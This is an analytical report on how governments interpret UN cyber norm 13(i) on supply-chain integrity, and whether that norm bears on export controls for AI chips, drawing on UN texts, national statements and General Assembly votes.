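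The checklist includes no export restrictions and no actions specifically on the spread of malicious tools. The closest entry, under norm 13(j) on reporting vulnerabilities, is about curbing their commercial distribution. A government therefore cannot cite the checklist as a recommendation to restrict exports. But the omission does not show that states reject export restrictions, because the checklist is expressly non-exhaustive.

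The 2025 final report covers the supply-chain norm in four parts of paragraph 34. Part (e) repeats some of the guidance, on good practices and cooperation, but leaves out the national risk frameworks and the passage on fair competition. Part (f) contains the proposal on commercial intrusion tools. In part (g), states encouraged manufacturers to put product security ahead of speed to market.

In paragraph 34(h), states noted the private sector's "crucial role" in keeping the supply chain open and secure and in preventing the spread of malicious tools and the use of harmful hidden functions. They also said governments should encourage companies to improve security in accordance with the laws of the countries "within which they operate". But one country might require a security feature that another prohibits, and the paragraph contains no rule for which law a chip company should follow.

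These texts do not all carry the same weight:

| Text | Matter relevant to supply chains | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Norm 13(i), 2015 | The two sentences of the norm | The experts agreed on it, and the General Assembly called on states to be guided by their report |
| Implementation guidance, 2021 | Risk frameworks, hidden functions and fair competition | The experts agreed on it, and the Assembly welcomed their report |
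| Voluntary checklist, 2024 | Eight suggested actions | The OEWG took note of it but did not finish it |
| Final report, 2025 | Parts of the guidance, intrusion tools, secure design and the role of companies | The OEWG adopted it by consensus, and the Assembly endorsed it |

By welcoming the 2021 report in resolution 76/19, the Assembly expressed approval of it. To "take note" is weaker, since the Assembly explained in a 2001 decision that the phrase implies neither approval nor disapproval. States had hoped to agree on the checklist by July 2025, but several had reservations, and Kastelic mentions others that opposed it outright. In its final report, the UN OEWG recommended that discussion of the checklist continue in the Global Mechanism "with a view to its finalization".

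It is usually best to quote the norm together with the 2021 guidance. The checklist adds little to the guidance, and others can object that states never approved it. The verbs in the 2025 report also need care, because states "continued to emphasize" the need for cooperation on supply chains but only "proposed" the steps on intrusion tools.

### Is an AI chip a malicious ICT tool?

Someone who wants the norm to support export controls might argue that AI chips are malicious ICT tools because developers need them to train AI models, which can help attackers write malicious software. On that reading, states should seek to prevent the chips' proliferation.

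The ordinary meaning of the words counts against this conclusion. "Malicious" describes the tool, and an AI chip is a tool for fast arithmetic. The same chip can train a model that writes ransomware, one that detects it, or one that reads medical scans. Even the middle reading, which covers products whose main function is intrusion, clearly excludes a general-purpose chip.

The context supports the same reading. In the 2025 report, states observed that AI models had "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, including through AI-generated malware, so they were aware of the danger that the argument relies on. But in the same paragraph they described technologies as "neutral in and of themselves" and noted that emerging technologies can also provide security solutions. They did not call the models malicious tools, and the chips are one step further removed from any attack than the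 models are.

States said that measures against the market for commercial products designed to break into computers should not make it harder for states, especially developing countries, to obtain and use ICT tools for lawful purposes. The same caution applies more strongly to a processor that most buyers use for purposes other than breaking into computers.

The argument is also too broad. If a product is malicious because some users could do harm with it, then so are ordinary servers and programming languages. The norm contains no exception for allies, so a government that sincerely considered AI chips to be malicious tools would have to seek to prevent their spread everywhere, and no major exporter tries to stop its own companies from selling them to friendly countries.

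The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of chemical weapons expressly covers precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals, unless they are intended for a permitted purpose. The treaty's annex also lists particular precursors for control. The negotiators wanted to cover inputs as well as weapons, and they said so in the text. The cyber norm has no equivalent wording about the inputs to a malicious tool.

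There is a more modest argument for a restriction, which treats the chip as an input and the finished attack system as the malicious tool. The experts referred in 2021 to preventing the "development" of malicious tools as well as their proliferation, and denying an essential input is one way to prevent development. A supporter would need to show that:

- a particular buyer, or a clearly defined group of buyers, is likely to use the chips to develop tools for attacking computer systems
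- refusing the chips would make a real difference, given the other chips and rented computing power that the buyer could obtain
- the restriction leaves lawful uses alone as far as possible
- the restriction complies with the exporter's obligations under international law.

This argument could give reasonable political support to refusing a licence for a known hacking group's front company. It gives much less support to a rule covering every data centre in a large country, because most of the computing there has nothing to do with cyberattacks. It also does not help a government mainly concerned with the design of conventional or nuclear weapons. That concern may be a good reason for an export control, but the second sentence of norm 13(i) is about attacks on information systems and hidden functions in ICT products.

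Some products come closer to being malicious tools. For example, a company might sell a server that has AI chips and a preloaded model built for intrusion. The complete system could be a malicious tool because of what the seller designed it to do, but the same chips sold separately would not be.

### Does the norm forbid attacks on supply chains?

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 150 technology companies, argues that the norm on supply-chain integrity does not prohibit states from attacking supply chains. It says states have "clearly not" understood the call for reasonable steps as such a prohibition. It cites the attack on SolarWinds, a software provider, in which intruders compromised the company's update system and could then enter its customers' networks.

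The norm's wording partly supports the coalition. It lacks the phrase "should not conduct or knowingly support", which states used in the norms on critical infrastructure and emergency response teams. Demidov and Persi Paoli distinguish "positive" norms, which encourage states to take protective action, from "negative" ones, and by that distinction norm 13(i) is mainly positive. Of the eight supply-chain initiatives they compared in 2019, five had positive norms, two had negative ones and one was mixed. They thought negative norms were harder to apply because it is difficult to prove who carried out an attack and the states concerned have little incentive to comply.

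The coalition has proposed an additional, much more direct norm. States should not conduct cyber operations that compromise the "general availability, security, integrity or confidentiality" of commercial ICT products and services, or allow people on their territory to do so. The proposal gives special attention to software updates and expressly includes spying. According to Kastelic, the OEWG ended without consensus on any new norm.

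The coalition is right that norm 13(i) contains no explicit ban, but it would be wrong to conclude that attacks are compatible with the norm. A government that secretly plants a backdoor in a chip is not seeking to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions. The experts also called on states in 2021 to refrain from uses of ICTs that are "not in line with the norms", so other governments can fairly criticise the backdoor as a departure from norm 13(i). The norm's text less clearly covers an attack that exploits an accidental flaw without adding anything to the product, although the experts recommended that states prohibit exploiting such flaws.

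Even the coalition's proposal would not cover an ordinary export control. It mentions the availability of products, which the existing norm does not, but it applies only to cyber operations, and refusing an export licence is not a cyber operation.

### Questions to put to a restriction

1. Which words support the restriction, and do they come from the norm, the guidance, the unfinished checklist or the 2025 report?
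2. Does the restriction protect users from an unsafe product, or protect other people from the user? The first sentence of the norm deals only with the former.
3. If the government alleges a hidden function, what is the function, who does not know about it, and what harm could it do?
4. If the government alleges a malicious tool, is that the chip itself or something that a buyer might develop with it? What evidence is there about this buyer?
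5. Did the government use transparent and objective criteria, and would it apply them to a similar product or buyer from a friendly country?
6. Did it consider lawful uses and other countries' ability to compete, as well as its own security?
7. Does the restriction comply with the state's binding obligations?

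## How to establish what states take the supply-chain norm to mean

Nobody has the authority to give a final interpretation of norm 13(i). No court hears disputes about it, and the Global Mechanism can explain it only if every member agrees. Anyone who wants to know how governments interpret it has to look at what those governments have agreed to, said, proposed and done.

Much of that material shows what governments want, which is easy to mistake for what they think the norm already means. A delegate who tells the UN that states should not restrict technology exports may be interpreting the norm, proposing a new one or complaining about a rival. Only the first is direct evidence of how the delegate's government reads the norm.

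### Agreed texts and explanations of position

An agreed text shows that every government could accept the words, but not that they all understood them in the same way. Diplomats sometimes choose a vague phrase because each side can interpret it in its own favour. The references to an open supply chain in the 2021 guidance and the 2025 final report may be examples. A government that has lost access to American chips could accept the 2025 report believing that a supply chain is open only if suppliers will sell to it, while an exporting government could accept it with a competitive market and common technical standards in mind.

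It helps to compare the final text with earlier drafts and rival proposals. If one side proposed a phrase that the final text lacks, that side cannot claim that everyone agreed to it. But the reason for leaving it out is often unknown. Other governments may have disliked the idea or thought the remaining words already covered it.

When states adopt a text, some also explain how they understand it or what they regret about it. These explanations are strong evidence of a government's own position, because the government gives them when it accepts the text, but they cannot change what other governments accepted. After the OEWG adopted its final report in July 2025, Russia and Israel made statements of this kind, and 11 countries including China, Iran and Russia issued a joint one. Kastelic cites them as evidence that governments still disagreed about whether the Global Mechanism should discuss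 a new legal regime or concentrate on the existing norms. A government that accepted the report without comment showed only that it found the report tolerable.

### National statements

The best national statement is an official text in which a government names norm 13(i) and explains what it thinks states should do under it. Few such texts exist. In July 2026 Colombia told the Global Mechanism that questions remained about how states would interpret the norms, and invited governments to publish their positions on specific norms. Its speech is in the transcript of the fourth meeting in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

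These transcripts are useful but need care, because the UN produces them by automatic speech recognition and does not treat them as official records. The transcript of the third meeting renders the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic initiative on commercial hacking tools, as the "POMOL process". The transcript of the fourth attributes to Bangladesh a speech that almost certainly came from Morocco, which the chair had announced as the next speaker. A keyword search can therefore miss a relevant passage, and it is safer to check a quotation against the recording or the delegation's written statement.

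Whom a speaker represents also matters. Kastelic counted over 800 interventions on norms in the second OEWG, including 22 each from the European Union and Russia, 17 from China, 15 from the United States and 10 from India. These counts are a poor measure of how many governments share a view, because the EU once spoke for 38 states in a single intervention, while another delegation might repeat its own position at every session.

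Private organisations do not speak for governments, even when their views are close to official policy. In *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), the Russian expert association NAIIS says that additional binding obligations could help preserve the integrity of ICT supply chains. The Russian government also wants binding rules, but the association's statement is not evidence of how the government interprets norm 13(i).

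### Domestic measures

A domestic measure is good evidence of what a state takes the norm to mean if the government itself says the measure implements the norm. In July 2026, for example, Italy told the Global Mechanism that it implements the supply-chain norm through its National Cybersecurity Agency, which certifies products and oversees security rules for important organisations.

The evidence from Canada is a little weaker. In the same debate, Canada described a new law, Bill C-8, which requires designated operators in finance, telecommunications and energy to manage supply-chain risks, among other duties. But it presented the law as an example of how to protect critical infrastructure, and did not say that the law implemented norm 13(i).

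If a government never connects a measure with the norm, the measure shows only the government's policy. American controls on AI chips, for instance, show how the United States treats chip exports, but they would show how it reads norm 13(i) only if American officials presented them as an application of the norm.

When a government clearly connects a measure to the norm, that shows it thinks the measure fits the norm, but not that the norm requires the measure or that other governments would agree that it fits. Governments often list measures that they adopted for other reasons, and much of what Italy described comes from EU law.

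### China

China objected to technology restrictions at the first OEWG's opening session in 2019, when the dispute was mainly about 5G mobile networks. The United States was pressing its allies to keep equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of those networks, and had restricted American exports to the company that May. In *Intervention by Counselor Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation, on Supply-Chain Security*, Wang (2019) accused certain countries of inventing a security problem to suppress a Chinese company. He said states should not "abuse national security as a pretext" for restricting technological cooperation, market access for ICT products or the export of high-tech products.

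This is the clearest Chinese statement against export restrictions in the UN cyber talks, but it has limits as evidence about norm 13(i). Wang did not mention the norm, and he offered the sentence as one of several points for states to discuss. He also objected to national security as a *pretext*, which leaves room for export limits with a genuine security purpose. China must accept that some limits have one, since it has had its own Export Control Law since 2020. Wang did not address the hard question of who decides whether a security purpose is genuine.

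The sentence also applies to buyers. If a government should not use national security as a pretext for limiting market access, China should not use it as a pretext for keeping foreign chips out of its data centres.

Wang based his argument on a draft code of conduct that China, Russia and other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group, had submitted to the UN in January 2015. Under the passage he quoted, states would try to secure their ICT supply chains. The aim was to prevent other states from "exploiting their dominant position" in resources, core technologies, products or networks to undermine others' "right to independent control" of ICT products, or to threaten their political, economic and social security.

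An export ban on advanced chips could well count as exploiting a dominant position in a core technology. But the passage is mainly advice to states, as buyers, to protect their own supply chains, and it might even encourage them to replace foreign chips with domestic ones. In 2019 Wang turned this advice into a rule for sellers, that states should not use their dominance to undermine the security of other states' supply chains.

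The draft code also helps in interpreting norm 13(i), because the experts who wrote the 11 norms later in 2015, including some from China and Russia, noted the draft code in their report. Both texts deal with supply-chain security, but the norm is about the confidence of end users and does not mention dominant positions or independent control. The comparison is fairly good evidence that the agreed norm does not contain the Chinese and Russian rule on dominance, though it does not show why the experts left the rule out.

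China repeated much of its position in the Global Initiative on Data Security, which it launched in 2020 and later submitted to the OEWG. The initiative calls for an open, secure and stable supply chain, and for governments to judge data security on evidence. It also asks suppliers to promise not to install backdoors or exploit users' dependence on their products. The League of Arab States and five Central Asian countries have since issued similar initiatives jointly with China, so the position has some support outside China. China's initiative has no explicit rule on export controls, so an opponent of chip controls would have to rely on its call for an open supply chain.

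In 2025 China came closer to interpreting the norm. In *Remarks by Mr. Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation*, Wang (2025) complained that some countries had stretched the idea of national security too far. He said their campaign against particular countries had spread from individual companies to the whole digital ecosystem and had "disrupted integrity of the supply chain". Norm 13(i) also uses the word "integrity", and Wang used it in the broad sense, in which a supply chain loses its integrity when states divide it for political reasons. However, he said this in a passage about threats. In his separate remarks on norms, he asked for common supply-chain rules and standards but did not claim that anyone had departed from norm 13(i).

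Wang also asked the OEWG to add a sentence to its final report saying that suppliers "should not install backdoors in their products and services" to obtain data illegally or control users' devices. He cited the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024 as proof that supply-chain security mattered, though he said the technical details were still unverified. China had proposed almost the same sentence in 2021, but states did not reach consensus on it.

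At the July 2026 plenary, China opposed the "man-made fragmentation of supply chains driven by political motives" when it listed subjects on which it wanted new norms. It also repeated its call for common rules and standards that would build on the existing consensus. China seems to think that the existing norm points in the right direction but needs more detail. This is a weaker position than claiming that the norm already rules out chip export controls.

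### Russia, Iran and other critics of restrictions

Russia brought the idea of dominance into the second OEWG. In a December 2021 paper, it proposed a norm that closely followed the wording of the 2015 draft code. The next year it proposed that states dominating information technology should not "deprive other States of control over ICT products and services". In 2024 it also opposed unsubstantiated cyberattack accusations that lead to sanctions and other restrictions.

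The most direct proposal came from Iran, which in 2022 asked for a norm under which states would not use ICT advances as a tool of coercion, including "limiting or blocking measures against targeted States". This wording might cover a refusal to license chips for a whole country, although an exporter could reply that it was limiting a military capability and not trying to coerce anyone. Iran also wanted states to prevent supply chains under their control from being abused to create vulnerabilities in products, which is much closer to what norm 13(i) already covers.

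In July 2026 Iran told the Global Mechanism that recent events had revealed important gaps in the existing norms. It listed the use of ICTs for unilateral coercive measures among the subjects that needed new norms. "Unilateral coercive measures" is the term that Iran and several other governments use for sanctions that the UN Security Council has not authorised. Iran's position that this subject needs a new norm makes it hard for Iran to argue that norm 13(i) already covers it.

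Cuba and Nicaragua complained about the same measures at the July session. In the UN transcript of the second meeting, Cuba argued that the American embargo limits its ability to deal with cyber threats. At the fourth meeting, Nicaragua said that such measures restrict access to technology, software and knowledge, and that they violate the UN Charter. The Charter is binding law, so a violation would make the measures illegal whatever norm 13(i) means. Nicaragua's complaint therefore does not show that the norm forbids them.

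These governments clearly dislike restrictions on technology. But they have mostly expressed this by proposing new rules or making arguments about the Charter, and neither is a direct interpretation of the supply-chain norm.

### The G7 and the United States

The best evidence that the norm can support export controls comes from the G7, whose members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a list of measures that they have taken under each of the 11 norms, they quote norm 13(i) in full and describe three kinds of step:

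- frameworks and standards that help companies oversee their suppliers, which may include labelling and certification
- government purchasing procedures that encourage better security
- support for the "proper and effective use of export-control regimes" to prevent the spread of malicious ICT tools and techniques.

The seven governments link each step on this list to the norm, so the list is direct evidence of how they interpret it. It shows that they regard export control as a legitimate way to follow the norm's second sentence. Anyone who claims that the norm is only about domestic security therefore has to explain why these governments understand it differently.

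But the G7 members limited the point to malicious tools and techniques and did not mention processors or computing power. To extend their position to AI chips, a government would have to argue that the chips are an essential input for a particular buyer's attack tools. Nothing in the list shows that the G7 members have accepted that argument.

The United Kingdom, Canada, France and Switzerland took a similar position in the OEWG. They proposed additional guidance for norm 13(i) that would encourage national measures against the spread of commercial tools made for breaking into computers. Because the proposal addressed what the existing norm means and how to apply it, it is better evidence of how these states interpret the norm than a proposal for a new norm would be.

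The United States has joined the G7's reading, but its own recent statements add little to it. In July 2026 it told the Global Mechanism to concentrate on the 11 existing norms and to stop "searching for gaps that do not exist", which suggests it would oppose a new norm on technology restrictions. It did not use norm 13(i) to defend its chip controls. If an American official did so, the claim would be new, and other governments could fairly ask which words of the norm supported it.

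### The EU, ASEAN and India

EU governments mostly present the norm as a matter of product security. Before the July 2026 plenary, the EU published an overview that follows the 2021 guidance and sets out the main laws and policies it uses to implement each norm. In its own statement, Italy mentioned certification, trusted procurement and the EU's NIS2 Directive, which requires important organisations to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers. Albania, a candidate for EU membership, said its certification rules contribute to supply-chain security. It is also adapting its law to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products.

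Like the 2021 guidance, these examples support testing the security of chips a government buys, but not refusing to export chips that pass. France, Germany and Italy have gone further as members of the G7, but only for malicious tools.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has published a checklist to help its members put the norms into practice. Thailand said in July 2026 that the checklist was guiding its next cybersecurity plan, for 2028 to 2032. Singapore had earlier suggested supporting norm 13(i) with security labels for internet-connected devices. A label lets buyers compare the security of products without preventing anyone from selling them.

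Thailand also said that any additional framework should not become "a means of technological exclusion". This suggests that Thailand would be wary of guidance that made advanced technology harder for developing countries to obtain. But the warning is about future rules, so it does not show how Thailand interprets the present norm. Thailand was also speaking only for itself, so the statement does not show that ASEAN as a whole shares the concern.

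India's reading is much harder to establish. Kastelic cites India's interventions on the technical infrastructure of the internet, malicious non-state groups and the capacity to identify attackers, but none on the supply-chain norm. Since June 2021, India has required its telecommunications companies to use approved products from trusted sources when they connect new equipment to their networks. This rule resembles the risk frameworks in the 2021 guidance, and it would be good evidence of India's reading if India presented it as implementing norm 13(i). By itself, the rule shows that India thinks some hardware restrictions are justified, but not what it thinks about foreign controls on chip exports.

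### Hardware and access to technology in July 2026

Governments made 35 statements in the July plenary's debate on norms, not counting replies to one another's accusations. None mentioned chips or export controls. Most called for better implementation of the 11 norms, and governments most often singled out the norms on critical infrastructure.

A few statements at the session came closer to the chip dispute:

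- Pakistan said that governments had repurposed commercial hardware, cloud infrastructure and software for military or intelligence work, which made non-proliferation very difficult. This resembles the reasoning behind chip controls, but Pakistan did not propose any.
- Türkiye suggested that states consider "responsible access" to the most sensitive capabilities of advanced AI models. It added that any measures should preserve beneficial civilian uses.
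- Algeria worried that a few actors would control advanced AI-enabled cyber capabilities while many countries lacked the infrastructure to defend themselves. It said that the digital divide could then become a security divide.

All three statements were about threats. They show that states other than the United States and China are also concerned about dangerous uses and about unequal access. But a government can share either concern without thinking that norm 13(i) provides the solution.

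The Global Mechanism's thematic groups hold their first meetings on 7–11 December 2026. China has asked the group on specific security challenges to consider its proposals, including those on supply chains, but many other delegations want that group to begin with ransomware and critical infrastructure. The meetings are informal, so a government's statement there about chips would be evidence of that government's view. It would become an agreed interpretation only if the plenary later adopted it.

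### The positions compared

The table separates what each government or group has said from what it means for chip restrictions.

| State or group | Position on supply chains | What it means for chip restrictions | Type and strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Supply chains should stay open and free of backdoors, and states should not use security as a pretext for restrictions | Opposes restrictions that it considers political | Official statements in 2019 and 2025, and a 2026 transcript. Clear as policy, but only indirect as a reading of the norm |
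| Russia | States that dominate technology should not deprive others of control over ICT products | Could be used against chip export controls | The 2015 draft code and failed proposals. Weak as a reading of the norm |
| Iran | States should not use technology for coercion, including through "limiting or blocking measures" | Opposes restrictions aimed at particular countries | A failed proposal, followed in 2026 by a statement that the norms have gaps. Weak as a reading |
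| Cuba and Nicaragua | Sanctions weaken a country's ability to defend its networks | Oppose sanctions that limit access to technology | 2026 transcripts. Nicaragua relied on the UN Charter, not norm 13(i) |
| G7 | Product security, careful purchasing and export controls on malicious tools | Supports controls on attack tools, with no mention of chips | A list of steps taken under the norm. Strong for malicious tools |
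| United States | Shares the G7 position and sees no need for new norms | Has not relied on the norm to defend its chip controls in these talks | The G7 list and a 2026 transcript |
| Switzerland | National measures should limit the spread of commercial hacking tools | Supports action on tools, with no mention of chips | A proposal for guidance on the norm. Fairly strong |
| EU | Certification, trusted procurement and secure products | Supports limits on unsafe chips in domestic systems | An implementation paper, with details from Italy. Strong for domestic security |
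| ASEAN members | Practical implementation, with labelling in Singapore and a warning about exclusion from Thailand | No common position | A regional checklist and separate national statements |
| India | No position on norm 13(i) among the interventions that Kastelic cites | Unknown | Its domestic telecommunications rule is not enough to establish a reading |

### Is any interpretation widely shared?

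No UN text sets the number of governments that must share an interpretation before it counts as common. Since every UN member has endorsed the 11 norms, a fairly strict standard makes sense, much as it does for treaties. A practical test is whether governments on both sides of the chip dispute have supported the interpretation, and whether any government has openly rejected it.

The view that states should act against harmful hidden functions easily passes this test. The norm itself includes it, and China has repeatedly asked for stronger language about backdoors. Governments still disagree about particular products, such as Nvidia's H20 chip, but usually over the facts.

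The view that governments should make products more secure at home has almost as much support. The G7, the EU and Singapore have described ways of doing this, and China wants common security standards. Agreement weakens when a government excludes a supplier because of its nationality. The excluding government may call this risk management, while the supplier's government calls it discrimination.

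Governments on both sides also want to limit the spread of tools made for cyberattacks. China proposed in 2023 that all countries commit to the non-proliferation of offensive cyber technology, and the G7 members list the same aim. They agree less on the means. The G7 explicitly includes export controls, whereas China left the rules for later discussion.

States have not agreed on either interpretation of norm 13(i) that would settle the chip dispute. No government in the table has interpreted the norm as supporting export controls on general-purpose AI chips. China comes closest to the opposite interpretation, that such controls damage the supply chain's integrity, but it has not clearly presented this as the norm's meaning. The G7's acceptance of some export controls shows that others do not read the norm as a general ban on them. A government may argue for either interpretation, but it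 should present the argument as its own, not as what states have agreed.

### What the failed proposals show

By the end of the second OEWG in 2025, states had not reached consensus on any of the proposed new norms. The record does not show that they considered the Russian and Iranian proposals and decided that technology restrictions were acceptable.

The OEWG did not vote, and one objection could block a proposal, so the outcome does not show whether most members supported or opposed it. General Assembly votes on the peaceful uses of technology are more informative because they show how each country voted.

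The other proposals failed too, including some that had nothing to do with trade restrictions. Kazakhstan wanted a norm on "zero trust", a security method that repeatedly checks every user and device. El Salvador wanted more protection for people who break into systems in good faith to find and fix flaws. Many governments wanted to concentrate on the existing norms, which gave them a reason to oppose new ones whatever their content. The failure of a particular proposal is therefore very weak evidence of what governments thought of it.

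China's proposal on backdoors also failed, but nobody could reasonably conclude from this that states approve of backdoors, because norm 13(i) already provides that they should seek to prevent harmful hidden functions. A government may reject a proposal because it dislikes the wording, distrusts the sponsor or thinks the existing text is enough.

The failures do show that the proposals are not agreed norms. A government that cites Iran's phrase about "limiting or blocking measures", or Russia's rule on dominance, is citing what one state wanted. The failed proposals also make it harder to argue that norm 13(i) already contains the same rules. Kastelic's list of proposals excludes restatements of existing norms, and Iran has described coercive measures as a subject that still needs a norm. This evidence is not conclusive, because a government may propose an explicit rule merely to remove doubt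 about an implied one. But a government that relies on the implied rule then has to show which part of norm 13(i) implies it.

In practice, the failure of proposals for a norm against restrictions helps exporting governments, because the existing norms leave an otherwise lawful chip control lawful. But such a control would be just as lawful if nobody had ever proposed a norm against restrictions. An exporting government can fairly say that states have not agreed to forbid its controls, but not that they have approved them.

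## What AI declarations and UN resolutions say about access to computing power

Intergovernmental texts on AI mostly favour wider access to the technology, but few address computing power and hardly any address export controls. The United States and China both accepted the two main UN General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024, neither of which mentions chips. The most direct criticism of export restrictions is in a separate series of Assembly resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology, which China sponsors and the United States and its allies vote against.

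### The two AI resolutions of 2024

The United States led resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The UN General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 21 March 2024, according to a reposted news agency report, *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (王, 2026). More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution covers only non-military AI. In it, governments resolved to narrow the digital divides between countries and called for helping developing countries with digital infrastructure and new technology.

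Both sides of the chip dispute can quote the resolution. Governments that want more access can cite its passages on digital divides, while those that restrict chips can cite the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to argue that hardware should not go to developers who ignore safety. The safety argument is rather weak, because the passages on safety concern how people design, test and use AI systems and set no conditions on who may buy the equipment. The United States also usually justifies its chip controls on military grounds, and the resolution does not cover military AI.

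China led resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in building AI capacity. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024, with over 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. In it, governments called for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. This is probably the most useful phrase in either resolution for opponents of chip controls, because a rule that requires a licence for Chinese buyers but not for British ones is discriminatory in the ordinary sense of the word.

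However, the United States had already controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China for more than 18 months when it co-sponsored the resolution. It is hard to believe that American diplomats understood the phrase as a promise to lift those controls, or that Chinese diplomats thought they did. China's sponsorship of the resolution did not mean that it accepted the controls either.

### The Global Digital Compact

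The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 is more specific about computing power. In it, governments committed to partnerships that increase access to AI resources, including computing power, open models and training data. They also promised to help developing countries build capacity in high-performance computing.

The General Assembly adopted the compact without a vote, as an annex to the Pact for the Future, after refusing to consider a Russian amendment. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says less exactly that all 193 member states adopted it.

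The compact clearly favours access to computing power, but it does not settle who should provide it or what kind it should be. A government could act on the compact without licensing the newest chips to every buyer, for example by paying for a university's cloud computing, sharing time on a national supercomputer or helping to build a regional data centre.

The compact may therefore be harder to reconcile with limits on remote access than with limits on shipping chips. A country that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. The American rule of November 2026 restricts some of that renting for companies headquartered in China, which removes one of their other ways to get computing power. The United States could reply that the compact's promises on high-performance computing are for developing countries. China calls itself a developing country, but the United States disputes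 this.

### What the peaceful-uses resolutions ask for

China brought a resolution on the peaceful uses of technology to the UN General Assembly in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The first, resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), refers throughout to "materials, equipment and technology" for peaceful purposes. An AI chip is equipment, although neither the 2021 nor the 2024 text mentions chips or AI.

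The idea comes from the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Members gave up or limited certain weapons, and the treaties recognise their right to the fullest possible exchange of related equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. A country that renounces chemical weapons, for example, should still be able to run a fertiliser industry. SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that none of these treaties obliges a member to transfer technology, and that all set conditions that the importing country must meet first. AI has no comparable treaty, so applying the idea to chips extends it by analogy.

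A General Assembly resolution has a preamble, which gives the background and reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly makes its requests. In the preamble of the 2021 resolution, the Assembly noted with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persisted. In the first operative paragraph, it urged states to promote cooperation and, in particular, not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken".

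That request is narrower than the complaint, because a restriction can be incompatible with an obligation only if the obligation already exists, for instance in a treaty. To show that an American chip control goes against the resolution, a government therefore has to find a binding rule elsewhere, and it could then rely on that rule and would hardly need the resolution. The Assembly also made the request "without prejudice" to states' duties to prevent the spread of weapons.

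The wording changed over the next three years. The committee report on the 2024 draft, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), contains the new text. Three of the changes matter for chips:

- The complaint became sharper and broader. The draft described restrictions as "undue and increasing" and extended the concern from developing countries to all member states, so China no longer needs to count as a developing country to rely on it. The draft also singled out "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law".
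- The demand on export-control groups became milder. In 2021 the Assembly said that such groups should be open to all states and should ensure "no restrictions" on the peaceful technology developing countries need. The 2024 draft asked them to be transparent and inclusive within their mandates, and to ensure "no undue restrictions".
- The draft mentioned "guiding principles" as one possible way forward. If states ever wrote such principles, these could say what makes a restriction undue.

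China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it used summit documents of the Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement, two large groups of mostly developing countries, as the basis for the passage about increasing restrictions. Many governments had therefore accepted similar language before the UN vote.

The resolutions do not define "undue," their most important word. It implies that some restrictions are justified. The United States can call its controls justified because the buyers might help the Chinese military, and China can call the same controls undue because most buyers are ordinary companies.

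The word "peaceful" causes a similar problem. A chip used peacefully to train a translation model one month may be used to design missiles the next. The 2024 draft warns against abusing the right to peaceful uses for "proliferation purposes", which in context means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That warning is less useful to an exporter worried about conventional weapons, which would do better to argue that military use is not a peaceful purpose.

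### How states voted

The UN General Assembly adopted the 2021 resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Support then rose to 94 votes in 2022 and 105 in December 2024, according to SIPRI. The Assembly adopted the fourth resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said it had again passed with a high vote, according to the state news agency's report *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026).

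The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each draft before the full Assembly does, and the numbers differ, so anyone quoting these figures should say which vote they come from. In November 2024 the committee approved the draft by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions. It also voted separately on whether to keep two paragraphs, a preamble paragraph criticizing export restrictions and the operative paragraph on further dialogue and guiding principles. These separate votes, which the UN General Assembly recorded country by country, are better evidence of states' views on export controls than the vote on the whole text.

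| Country | Complaint about export restrictions | Dialogue and guiding principles | Whole draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia | For | For | For |
| Brazil, Iran, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Abstained | For | For |
| Mexico | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | Against | Abstained |
| United States, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Against | Against | Against |
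| All votes (for, against, abstaining) | 87, 53, 22 | 94, 53, 17 | 102, 53, 25 |

The complaint about export restrictions had the least support of the three. Part of the gap is due to 11 countries, including Kenya and Viet Nam, that voted for the whole draft but have no recorded vote on that paragraph. Brazil, Iran, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Myanmar supported the draft but declined to endorse the complaint.

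Iran's abstention is surprising, because Iran had proposed a norm against "limiting or blocking measures" in the UN cyber talks. A recorded vote doesn't show a government's reasons, so the abstention is weak evidence of Iran's views. India's vote is easier to explain, because India takes part in the Wassenaar Arrangement and the paragraph included an accusation that states were using such control arrangements to impose unlawful measures. India may have been defending the arrangements more than any particular chip rule.

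Nearly all the governments that control the most important steps in making AI chips voted against the resolutions. The exception is Taiwan, which has no vote at the UN. So the resolutions do not record an agreement between the countries that sell this technology and the countries that want it.

### What governments said about their votes

When China introduced its 2022 draft resolution, its representative told the First Committee that unreasonable limits on developing countries' access to technology had received too little attention, according to the UN's *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. SIPRI reports that many governments saw the resolutions as an attempt to discredit the growing American controls on semiconductors and other technology bound for China. In the 2024 debates, some of these governments said so more or less openly, and blamed China's policy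 of sharing civilian technology with its military for making exports difficult to control.

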